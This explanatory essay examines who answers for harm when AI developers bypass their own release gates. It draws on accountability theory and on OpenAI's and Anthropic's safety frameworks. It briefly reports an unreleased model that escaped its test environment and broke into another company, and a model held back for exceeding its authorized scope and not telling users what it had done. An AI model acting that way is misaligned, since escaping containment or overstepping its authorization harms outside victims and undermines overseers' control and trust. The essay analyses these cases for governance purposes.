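# Accountability gaps when AI models are released without passing their evaluation gates

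## Evaluation gates and what it means to be accountable

An evaluation gate is a point that an artificial intelligence (AI) model may pass only after its developer has run specified tests and someone with authority has judged the results. Developers use gates because they cannot determine a large model's abilities from its design, and they discover much of what it can do, including how it could help a criminal, by testing it. Sometimes a gate fails because the tests miss something. People also bypass gates by moving a model through without the required evidence or judgement. If harm follows, there may be an accountability gap, in which nobody has to answer for the harm even though identifiable people made the decisions that led to it.

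Suppose a company has announced that it will release a new language model in ten days. Its own rules call for ten days of automated safety tests, then ten days in which hired security experts try to get the model to help them break into computer networks. The chief executive keeps the release date. The evaluation team runs the automated tests, finds nothing over the limit and reports this accurately, adding a line that the expert tests had not been done. A vice-president approves the launch. Six weeks later a criminal group uses the model to get into a hospital's network, and the hospital cancels operations for four days.

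The hospital has nobody to put its questions to, although everyone involved can truthfully account for their own part. The head of evaluations reported exactly what her team had found. The vice-president approved the release based on a report in which no result was over the limit. The chief executive set a date but never told anyone to drop a test. The engineers who switched the model on had a signature approving it.

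### The parts of a gate

A working gate has tests, a pass criterion, a judge and the power to stop a release. The criterion has to be set before the results come in, since otherwise people can choose one that fits the results. A judge is needed because results are rarely clear. For example, a model may do badly at a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers prompted it poorly. The judge's refusal has to prevent the release. One person may do all the judging, or an assessor may review the evidence while an approver authorizes the release. In the second arrangement, it matters a lot whether the assessor can block the release or only advise against it.

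An evaluation is a gate only if a bad result can stop the release. A developer may run the same test out of curiosity, or to have a number for the announcement, without a bad score obliging anyone to act. One way to tell the difference is to ask what happens if the result is bad and what happens if there is no result. The invented company had an answer only to the first question. Under its rules, a score over the limit would hold the model, but the vice-president treated a missing score as a score under the limit. If a missing score counts as a pass, anyone facing a deadline can get past the gate by skipping the evaluation.

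The pass criterion is also weak because the developer usually writes it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes how machine-learning systems are usually built. A team trains many versions, picks the "best" by a metric of its own choosing, and keeps remodelling and tuning until the model clears a threshold that the developers have specified. This is a reasonable way to improve a product, but it does little to settle whether the product should be released, because the team can keep trying until the model passes.

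### Kinds of release

"Release" covers several acts, which differ mainly in how much the developer can take back. In a public release through the developer's own servers, anyone may use the model, but the developer keeps possession of it. The developer can add a filter, cut off an abusive user or withdraw the model, though customers who have built products on it will object. A limited preview opens the model only to chosen customers or testers. Fewer people can misuse it, and the preview may supply some of the evidence that a gate requires.

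Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff use the model, perhaps to write software, before or without any public release. A gate that applies only to the public launch does not cover this use, even if the model has already been in use inside the company for months with access to its code.

Releasing a model's weights is different again, because the developer cannot recall them. The weights are the numbers fixed by training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Copies spread to machines the developer does not control. If the invented company ran its model on its own servers, it could take the model down after the attack and carry out the missing ten days of tests. If it had published the weights, it could not have undone the release, so by signing the same approval the vice-president would have accepted a much larger residual risk (the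 risk that remains after safeguards).

### Four things that people call responsibility

Someone who asks who was "responsible" for the hospital's four days may be asking any of four questions.

The question may be about causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* treats some causal contribution as a condition of moral responsibility, since it makes no sense to blame someone who had no control over the events and could not have avoided the accident by acting differently. But the harm had several causes, including the criminals, the engineers and the date.

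Or the question may be about whose job the tests were. They were the job of the head of evaluations. She did as much testing as there was time for and reported the rest as undone, so she met her responsibility in this sense, even though the hospital still shut its operating theatres.

Legal liability concerns whom the law punishes or requires to pay, and it can fall on the company rather than the people who made the decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must compensate leaves out much of what is useful in the idea of responsibility. A settlement could cover the hospital's costs without anyone ever explaining why the expert round did not happen.

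Accountability also means having to explain a decision to somebody entitled to hear the reasons. The invented company has many causes and tasks, and perhaps a liable defendant, but its rules don't name a risk owner, a person who accepts the remaining risk and must act and answer for it if it materialises. Cooper and colleagues point out that the person who answers need not be the one who did the damage. A society may choose someone because they hold a senior position, can explain what happened, or have the money to pay.

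### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the standard account of accountability in the sense of answering for one's conduct. Bovens wanted a way to find out whether European Union officials were accountable, but he thought the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions", so he defined it narrowly. He describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An arrangement must have all of these elements to meet his definition.

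The actor in the invented case could be the company, the chief executive or the vice-president. The forum must be a particular person or body, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist. If the actor is the vice-president, who approved the release, the only forum the company provides is the chief executive, who is the vice-president's superior and who kept the release date.

Bovens also requires the actor to feel obliged to give an account, though the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit. A company that publishes a reflective blog post because its lawyers think this prudent does not meet the requirement, because it is still free to say nothing. The account must also concern the actor's conduct. Many developers publish a system card, a report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards. The invented company's card might honestly record that the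 expert round was unfinished. That is information about the model, but the card need not say who decided to launch anyway or why, so it can leave out the vice-president's conduct.

An account differs from an announcement in that, on Bovens's definition, somebody must be able to insist on answers and then judge them good or bad. The hospital's managers might ask whether anyone proposed a delay, what it would have cost, and who read the line about the missing round. The consequences can be fines, discipline, resignation, or merely the ordeal of explaining oneself on television. They need only be possible, and the forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen, for example, can often only expose a failing and leave parliament to act on it. By the same reasoning, an assessor without a veto can still be part of an accountability relation, provided the findings reach a board willing to act.

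Bovens makes two distinctions that matter for gates. He separates accountability from transparency, because openness does not by itself bring scrutiny by a specific forum. He also separates it from control, because orders and incentives control people without requiring anyone to justify anything. Accountability in his sense comes after the fact, while a gate comes before it. The two are still connected, since people who expect hard questions later tend to adjust what they do now, and Bovens counts a forum's veto among the possible consequences of being held to account. A vice-president who knew that the board would question her if harm occurred would probably have read the line about the outstanding round more carefully.

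In his framework, officials face many forums at once, each with its own criteria. If the launch slips, the chief executive and the investors will soon want the vice-president to explain why. She is fully accountable for the launch date but not for the tests, which probably makes her more likely to release a model that has not passed them than to delay the launch.

The scheme needs care when applied to companies because Bovens wrote about public bodies, which already owe explanations to parliaments, courts and auditors. A hospital has no right to an explanation from a software company unless a contract, a statute or the company's own rules provide one. In business, therefore, someone often has to create the forum.

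### The problem of many hands

Even a willing forum has to decide whom to hold to account. In his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in many ways to a decision of the modern state, so it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson thought that the usual remedies, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everybody, both distort what responsibility is.

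Bovens sets out four ways to deal with the problem. A forum can treat the organisation itself as the actor, which is quick because the forum need not find out who did what. It can hold the person at the top accountable, though that person then takes all the blame and may deserve little of it. It can hold any member answerable for the whole organisation, which suits few bodies other than a small cabinet. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which Bovens considers the most morally adequate approach. In his example, the fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, it makes a substantial difference whether someone ordered the secret accounts, condoned them or merely processed the data.

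Thompson also favours the individual route. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) holds a person responsible for an outcome if his act or omission was one of its causes and he acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Thompson's treatment of the excuses matters here because the vice-president could use every one of them.

The executive might say that someone else would have signed. Thompson replies that if this excuses her, it excuses the next person too, until nobody is responsible. He concludes that an act should count as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. She might also say that she did not know the model could break into networks. Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and to be responsible an executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were probable, not the particular mistake.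 His example is a strong incentive to finish a job fast, which raises the risk that safety suffers. Finally, she might say that the date left her no choice. People who say this usually mean that they did not choose their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The right response is to ask which options she really had. She could have asked for ten more days, or opened a limited preview in the meantime.

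Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly, which suits evaluation gates unusually well. Too many people contributed to the environmental harm of the Gulf of Mexico oil spill to count, but it is possible to start naming those who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, many people, most of them criminals, contributed to "the attack on the hospital", but perhaps only three contributed to "the release of a model with half its safety tests undone".

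Thompson concedes that even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the damage may exceed the sum of the shares. He therefore wants organisations to appoint independent, well-informed overseers who are responsible for the organisation's design, so that someone can be blamed next time. A full public account also does not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 published 567 pages and declined to assign individual blame. One of its chairmen later explained that a list of names would have broken up the commission.

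Some philosophers think the difficulty is overstated. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) reply to Thompson that claims of a shortfall "in principle" are too hasty and arise mainly from how people look for responsible individuals. This disagreement matters less for gates, because both sides expect careful analysis to find more responsible people than the first search does, and the invented company's records would show who signed. The gap in that company is that the signatory has no duty to explain herself.

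In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. She argued that the most visible causes of a mishap often do not coincide with its "locus of decision making". Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the four levels at which she saw this happen: companies make software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions, separate groups write its parts and borrow parts from others, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail in ways that look like faults in the code. Machine learning adds another layer because a firm may build its product on a general-purpose model that a second firm trained. If the second firm was vague about the model's intended uses, some of the blame may belong there. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

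In the hospital's case, the visible causes are an intruder and some text a model produced. The decision to release the model without passing its evaluation gates came six weeks earlier, in a conversation about the schedule, and an investigation that starts with the intrusion may never uncover it.

Another of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability, which she called "bugs", applies directly to skipped tests. Software makers present errors as inevitable, and so as nobody's fault. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible with machine learning, where some error is built into the statistics. They imagine a system for spotting skin cancer whose tests indicate 94% accuracy. If it performs that well in use, the developers can say they expected the remaining mistakes, but if it does much worse, the shortfall needs explaining. A developer that skips the test has no such figure,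 so nobody can tell an expected error from a negligent one.

### The responsibility gap of learning machines

The gap in the invented company is easy to confuse with the one Andreas Matthias described in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. He argued that learning machines would cause harms for which no human could fairly be blamed. In his view, people have enough control to be held responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. The operating manual for an ordinary machine transfers control to the user, who is responsible for the result of using it as described. The maker is responsible if the machine departs from that description. But a machine that keeps learning after delivery changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do. In one of his examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor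 for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines and will therefore face harms for which the traditional ways of assigning responsibility do not work.

Matthias's argument concerns the machine's behaviour, whereas an accountability gap at an evaluation gate concerns what people did before the machine was released, such as bringing the launch forward. Matthias allows for this distinction in a footnote, where he says that the lift's maker might still be responsible for selling lifts of that type without a proper warning of the dangers. That possibility, which he calls "a different point", is the one that matters for a release decision.

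His account of neural networks also strengthens the case for testing them. Nobody can read what a network has learned by opening it, he writes, so people have to infer its behaviour by trying inputs and observing the outputs. He accepts that testing cannot fully check a system that keeps learning in use, and that good average performance does not rule out a particular error. But if testing is the only way to find out what a model will do, people who cancel the tests are choosing not to know, and Thompson would not accept their ignorance as an excuse.

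The vice-president may still say that nobody could have predicted the attack, and she may be right. The security experts might have spent their ten days and found nothing, in which case the missing round made no difference to the hospital and she is less to blame for its four lost days. If they had finished and passed the model, and it had then done something no test could reveal, the case would be much closer to the one Matthias describes. But she accepted an unmeasured risk on behalf of people who had not been asked, and she could explain why without knowing anything about how neural networks learn.

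## Who approves a model release at the large AI developers

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model, according to an appendix to the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the same appendix, a committee advises on the decision and the board of directors can reverse it. In November 2026, OpenAI gave the top rating on the framework's scale to a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

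The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one. The attack on the invented hospital would fall far below this definition, but OpenAI would still test such a model's hacking ability.

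### From the first test to a recommendation

OpenAI first has to decide whether its framework applies. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents for internal use if they are a substantial advance in capability, and changes to an existing model such as publishing its weights. Smaller updates count only if they bring an "unexpectedly" large increase in capability. This is slightly circular, since staff may need to test an update to find out how large the increase is. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides the doubtful cases.

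OpenAI chooses a version of a model still in development to examine if its forecasts suggest that the model could be dangerous before release. These forecasts can be wrong. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring an unreleased model that escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20% extra computing.

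Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. The company decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Testers try to measure the model's full abilities by using its strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better techniques.

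The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include laboratory studies, tests by outside organisations, and red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model do something harmful.

Unlike the invented company's rules, OpenAI's framework does not require a round of expert testing for every model. If the automated scores stay below the set levels, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend nothing further. A release with good automated results and no expert testing, like the one in the invented case, could therefore comply with OpenAI's framework. This is reasonable if the automated tests reliably detect dangerous models, and OpenAI says it will use periodic deep dives to check that they do. But OpenAI also says it relies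 on tests that scale partly because it is releasing models more often, so the group may be deciding whether to request a slow test while the next launch is approaching.

If a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It sets out the ways severe harm could happen, which safeguards address each one, how well they work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group may then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different release conditions. OpenAI asks the group to keep any further actions "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

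OpenAI has a lot of discretion over whether outsiders check this work. It commits to using third-party testers if they are available and it judges that a deployment warrants them, and the group "may opt" to seek independent opinions. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, still do much of the testing internally. Google, for example, combines automated tests with red-teaming by its own specialist teams. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems.

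### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't stop a release. OpenAI states that its leadership may decide without the group's participation and that the group can't "filibuster". The rule is presumably meant to keep the group from blocking a launch by never finishing its review, but it also means that a release can go ahead without a recommendation. This would be similar to the mistake the vice-president made in the invented company, when she treated a missing test score as a pass.

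OpenAI's leadership, which the group advises, also appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a designee. A member who repeatedly advises against launches can stay beyond their term only if the person who wanted to launch reappoints them.

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including "accepting any residual risks". This is close to having a risk owner, though the same person both approves the release and accepts the risk. OpenAI does not commit to disclosing publicly whether the chief executive delegated a particular decision, or to whom. It promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, possibly only in summary, but that reasoning may not identify who made the decision.

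The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can review decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision. Formally, this makes the board a forum in Bovens's sense. But the committee does not have to approve a release beforehand, and the framework lets it choose which releases to review. The board could reverse a decision to offer a model through OpenAI's servers and have the model withdrawn, but a reversal would come too late if OpenAI had published the weights.

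Employees provide another check because they can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations. A chief executive who overrode the group would therefore have to expect some of them to find out, though they couldn't prevent the release.

### The framework written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

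The new document has a section that assigns responsibility to two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI refers readers back to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on how it decides to deploy a model. A regulator can learn from this section which company to pursue, but the hospital's managers could not learn whom to question about a launch.

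OpenAI's rules on residual risk are firmer about when a model can be deployed than about who decides. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved", a phrase that leaves out the approver. OpenAI also commits to writing down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that justification fail. It reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

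The release gate for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, is much weaker than for other risks. OpenAI has graded risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It believes that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. That may be right, since a single persuasive message looks much the same whether it comes from a campaigner or an influence operation. But under this approach, nobody has to judge a test result for manipulation before the model is released.

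OpenAI added a further layer of review on 18 November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage, including the move to internal use. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group receives a Capabilities Report on every covered model, but the post says only that determinations from the new reviews "may be reviewed" with the group. OpenAI may want to spare the group routine cases, but the phrase leaves open who decides which cases are routine.

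The two frameworks distribute the roles as follows.

| Decision | Assessor | Approver | Body able to block or reverse | Named person as risk owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release under the Preparedness Framework | Testing staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board may reverse | No; the role goes to the chief executive or a designee |
| Release in the EU under the Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts where available | Not stated separately; refers to the Preparedness Framework | Directors of OpenAI Ireland have oversight, with no stated veto | No; OpenAI Ireland is responsible for compliance |
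| Change to the Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board may reverse | No |
| Change to the Frontier Governance Framework | Legal department and relevant staff | Not stated | Two boards receive material changes for oversight | No |

### Changing the requirement

A developer that cannot meet a requirement in its own safety policy may be able to change the requirement. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy among the features that developers' policies share. Policies need updating because tests and models change quickly, but a developer can use the same procedures to remove a condition for halting.

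At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation to the chief executive, who decides as usual. The chief executive, who has to meet the framework's requirements, can therefore relax them unless the board intervenes.

In 2025, OpenAI's rules for Critical models depended on a standard it had not yet written. OpenAI said it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet that standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra and said it was rewriting the framework.

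On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards the company would require. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it described full safety cases as an aspiration. By November the company was offering GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers.

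A Critical rating requires OpenAI to stop only until it has specified safeguards that it judges adequate. Waiting to write the details is reasonable, because it is hard to design safeguards for abilities that no model has yet shown. But it means that OpenAI sets the standard when it already has a model it wants to release, which makes it tempting to choose a standard that the model can meet.

Under the framework, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements in an area where another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm what the other company has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

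The argument for this clause is that withholding a dangerous ability does little good if criminals can already get it elsewhere. An objection is that competitors could keep lowering their standards in response to one another. The requirement to remain more protective prevents part of this, because if two companies both had the clause, the less careful one could not use the other's conduct to justify going lower. But OpenAI could still lower its standard to just above that of a careless company without the clause.

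A developer may also find it difficult to confirm what a competitor has done. OpenAI said in a November 2026 essay that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. If so, OpenAI could rarely use the clause honestly.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to make an announcement when it makes this routine judgement. A competitor's release could therefore make the same safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering a requirement. OpenAI could reply that the conditions in the competitor clause cover any real reduction, but the framework does not define the difference between a reduction and an ordinary judgement.

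Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board must approve them, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to keep itself accountable. This is stricter than OpenAI's procedure, in which the board can reverse a change but does not have to approve it.

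Board approval has not prevented Anthropic from dropping commitments. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL) and promised to define ASL-4, including tests that would give warning of the next level, by the time it reached ASL-3. It changed how the levels worked in October 2024, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. The policy then contained broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and rejected the suggestion that it could change its policy at any time, citing its approval procedure.

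A larger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This exception can apply even if the competitor has been careful, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only when a competitor has released something dangerous with weaker safeguards.

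The argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a less cautious one. OpenAI said that pausing training and evaluation in September 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But outsiders could enforce the old pledge more easily, at least by embarrassing the company, because they could ask whether the safeguards were adequate and whether Anthropic had paused. Now they also have to argue about the size of Anthropic's lead, which Anthropic can estimate better than they can.

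### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI (2023) created a Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group when it introduced the first version of its framework. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), which relayed the report for the technology news site The Next Web, OpenAI divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

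An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web published the denial above its original article and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

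The two accounts are closer than they first appear. According to Constantin, nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams now lead the work by subject. They disagree about whether those staff still form a team, and an organisation chart would probably not settle that. Constantin worried that no single team now saw all the risks together. OpenAI could answer that Jain sees them together, since all the leaders report to Jain.

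The denial made public for the first time who leads this work at OpenAI. But accepting the residual risk is a separate job from leading the assessors, and the Preparedness Framework assigns it to the chief executive or a designee. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published two months before the reported change, lists a Head of Preparedness and a Head of Safety Systems as separate posts, both entitled to propose changes to the rules. The spokesperson's published reply did not mention a Head of Preparedness, which leaves the status of that post unclear.

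### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorization, or for telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorized scope and getting it to persist when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at persisting than earlier models.

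This is evidence that a developer can stop a release on safety grounds, even when the model has improved in a way customers would notice. It is less clear which gate the model failed. Staying within scope is not one of the three abilities the Preparedness Framework tracks, although OpenAI lists following instructions as one possible argument that a highly capable model is safe to deploy. In the remarks CBS News reported, Jain referred to an "extremely high bar" but gave no score. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the model missed a limit OpenAI had set in advance or whether someone looked at the results and decided they weren't good enough.

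CBS News attributes the decision to the company. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. The head of safety might have recommended holding the model back and the chief executive agreed, or the chief executive might have delegated the whole decision to Jain. The board could also have intervened. The chief executive is the most likely decision-maker, because the framework assigns the decision to that role unless someone else has been designated, but neither the framework nor the news report identifies who decided.

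Few people will ask who made the decision when a company has been cautious. But if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and the model had exceeded its authorization inside a customer's network, the customer would want to know who had accepted that risk. A similar announcement from the head of safety would not have told them.

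## How skipping a gate separates approval from responsibility

Anyone who investigates a harmful release has to rely largely on what people wrote down before it. A working gate produces test results, but it should also leave a record of the decision, containing:

- the exact version of the model that the assessors judged, with its settings and safeguards
- the pass criterion, and the date on which someone set it
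- the name of the approver
- any objections, and the approver's answers to them
- the residual risk that the developer accepted
- the name of the risk owner
- the trigger for withdrawal, meaning the event or finding that would oblige the developer to restrict the model or take it down

The version matters because developers keep adjusting a model until launch, so earlier test results may not apply to the version they release. The approver and the risk owner can be the same person, but the record needs both entries because someone may agree to a launch without agreeing to take responsibility for the consequences. A trigger makes it harder to do nothing after a problem appears. If the invented company had promised to withdraw its model after one confirmed break-in, managers who kept it running after the attack on the hospital would have had to explain why.

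The company had only a signature, a set of automated scores and a line about the missing expert tests. Nobody had described the residual risk, agreed to take responsibility for it or set a trigger.

### Six kinds of bypass

People can get past a gate in at least six ways, which damage different parts of the record.

| Bypass | What happens | What usually goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Someone decides that the gate does not apply to this release | Everything, except sometimes the name of whoever granted the exemption |
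| Shortened testing | Assessors run fewer tests, or run them for less time | A sound estimate of the residual risk, and the objections that fuller tests would have prompted |
| Release before the report | The approver decides before the assessors finish | The objections, the residual risk and any judgement against the criterion |
| Substitution of weaker evidence | The approver accepts an easier test, or results from another model | The version judged, or the criterion written for the proper test |
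| Overruling of a warning | The approver goes ahead against an assessor's advice | The objection, if nobody wrote it down, and often the risk owner |
| Changing the rule | The developer relaxes the criterion so that the model passes | The original criterion, and any sign that the model fell short of it |

Granting a waiver means admitting that a requirement applies and deciding to proceed without meeting it, while granting an exemption means deciding only that the release falls into a category the rules leave out, such as minor updates. The person who grants an exemption may never have looked at the model, so even if the records name them, an investigator may learn little from them about why the developer thought the release was safe.

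Shortened testing is hard to spot from the results. After three days of a ten-day programme, assessors can truthfully report that no score was over the limit, and they could report the same thing after all ten. At the invented company, the head of evaluations' report would have looked complete if she had not added a line about the missing round.

If the approver releases the model before the report is ready, the assessors may still finish the report and file it a week later. It then appears to have supported the decision, unless someone compares the dates. A bad result is also much harder to act on after release, because the assessors would be asking the approver to reverse a public launch. That is more embarrassing than delaying one, and probably nobody has agreed beforehand who would do it.

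A team can complete every part of the form with weaker evidence. For example, it might skip the expert attack on the new model and use last year's results from its predecessor, arguing that the two are similar. Sometimes they are, and the substitution is sensible. But a board member who sees "expert testing: passed" would need to know a fair amount about both models to ask whether the old results apply to the new one.

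Overruling a warning can leave the fullest record of the six, because an assessor has finished the work and reached a view. But the warning can become milder as it moves up the company. For example, a tester writes that the model helped with a break-in on four of twenty attempts, and her manager summarizes this as "some remaining concerns". The approver sees a yellow box on a slide and overrules the warning without having seen the tester's result.

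Changing a rule moves the decision to people who may know nothing about the model. If a board relaxes a limit in March and an executive approves a release in April, the board can say it only changed the policy, and the executive can say the model complied with it. Developers do need to revise their rules, as the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic showed, but an investigator can connect the two decisions only if the people who proposed the change recorded which model prompted it.

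### A worked example

The following figures are invented, to illustrate why a reasonable approver might skip a test that is worth doing. Suppose that finishing the tests would delay a launch by ten days, at a cost of $2 million a day, or $20 million in all. There is a 5% chance that the model has a serious flaw, which would cause $2 billion of harm after release. The test would catch such a flaw 60% of the time. The expected harm that testing avoids is therefore:

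5% × 60% × $2 billion = $60 million

Counting everyone's gains and losses, the test is clearly worthwhile, since it avoids $60 million of expected harm for $20 million.

An approver who bears only part of the harm may gain by skipping the test. Suppose that after a disaster there is a 50% chance that anyone traces the decision to the approver, who would then bear 40% of the harm through damages and lost business. The approver's expected share is 50% × 40%, or 20%. Testing costs the approver $20 million and saves 20% of $60 million, or $12 million, so the approver is $8 million better off skipping it.

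Now suppose the company requires a signed record, which raises the chance of tracing the decision to 90%. The share becomes 90% × 40%, or 36%, and testing saves the approver $21.6 million. The approver is now $1.6 million better off testing, even though the record doesn't change the model or the test.

In general, testing benefits the approver if:

approver's share × expected harm avoided > cost of delay

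With these figures, testing is worthwhile for the approver only if their expected share of the harm is more than $20 million ÷ $60 million, or one third. Since the approver would bear 40% of the harm if traced, the chance of tracing must be above about 83%. If the approver would bear less than a third of the harm when traced, testing would not be worthwhile for them even if a record made tracing certain.

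The same sums give the range of risks where the approver's interest conflicts with everyone else's. Testing is worthwhile overall if the chance of a serious flaw is above about 1.7%. An approver with a 20% share would test only if that chance were above 8.3%, and one with a 36% share only if it were above 4.6%. The signed record therefore roughly halves the range in which the approver will skip a worthwhile test.

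The most important assumption is that the approver feels the whole cost of delay. This is roughly true of a company, but a vice-president does not personally lose $20 million when a launch slips. If the delay hurt her only half as much as the example assumes, she would prefer to test even without the record, because testing would count as a $10 million loss to her and skipping as a $12 million one. Her choice depends on how her share of the harm compares with her share of the delay. The vice-president in the example would hear about a delay within the hour, but people might never ask her about the harm, so she would probably still prefer to skip the test.

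The example also assumes that the approver can pay. Forty per cent of $2 billion is $800 million, which is more than a vice-president could pay. A company worth $500 million could pay for at most a quarter of the harm, so its share would stay below the one-third threshold even if everyone knew it was to blame.

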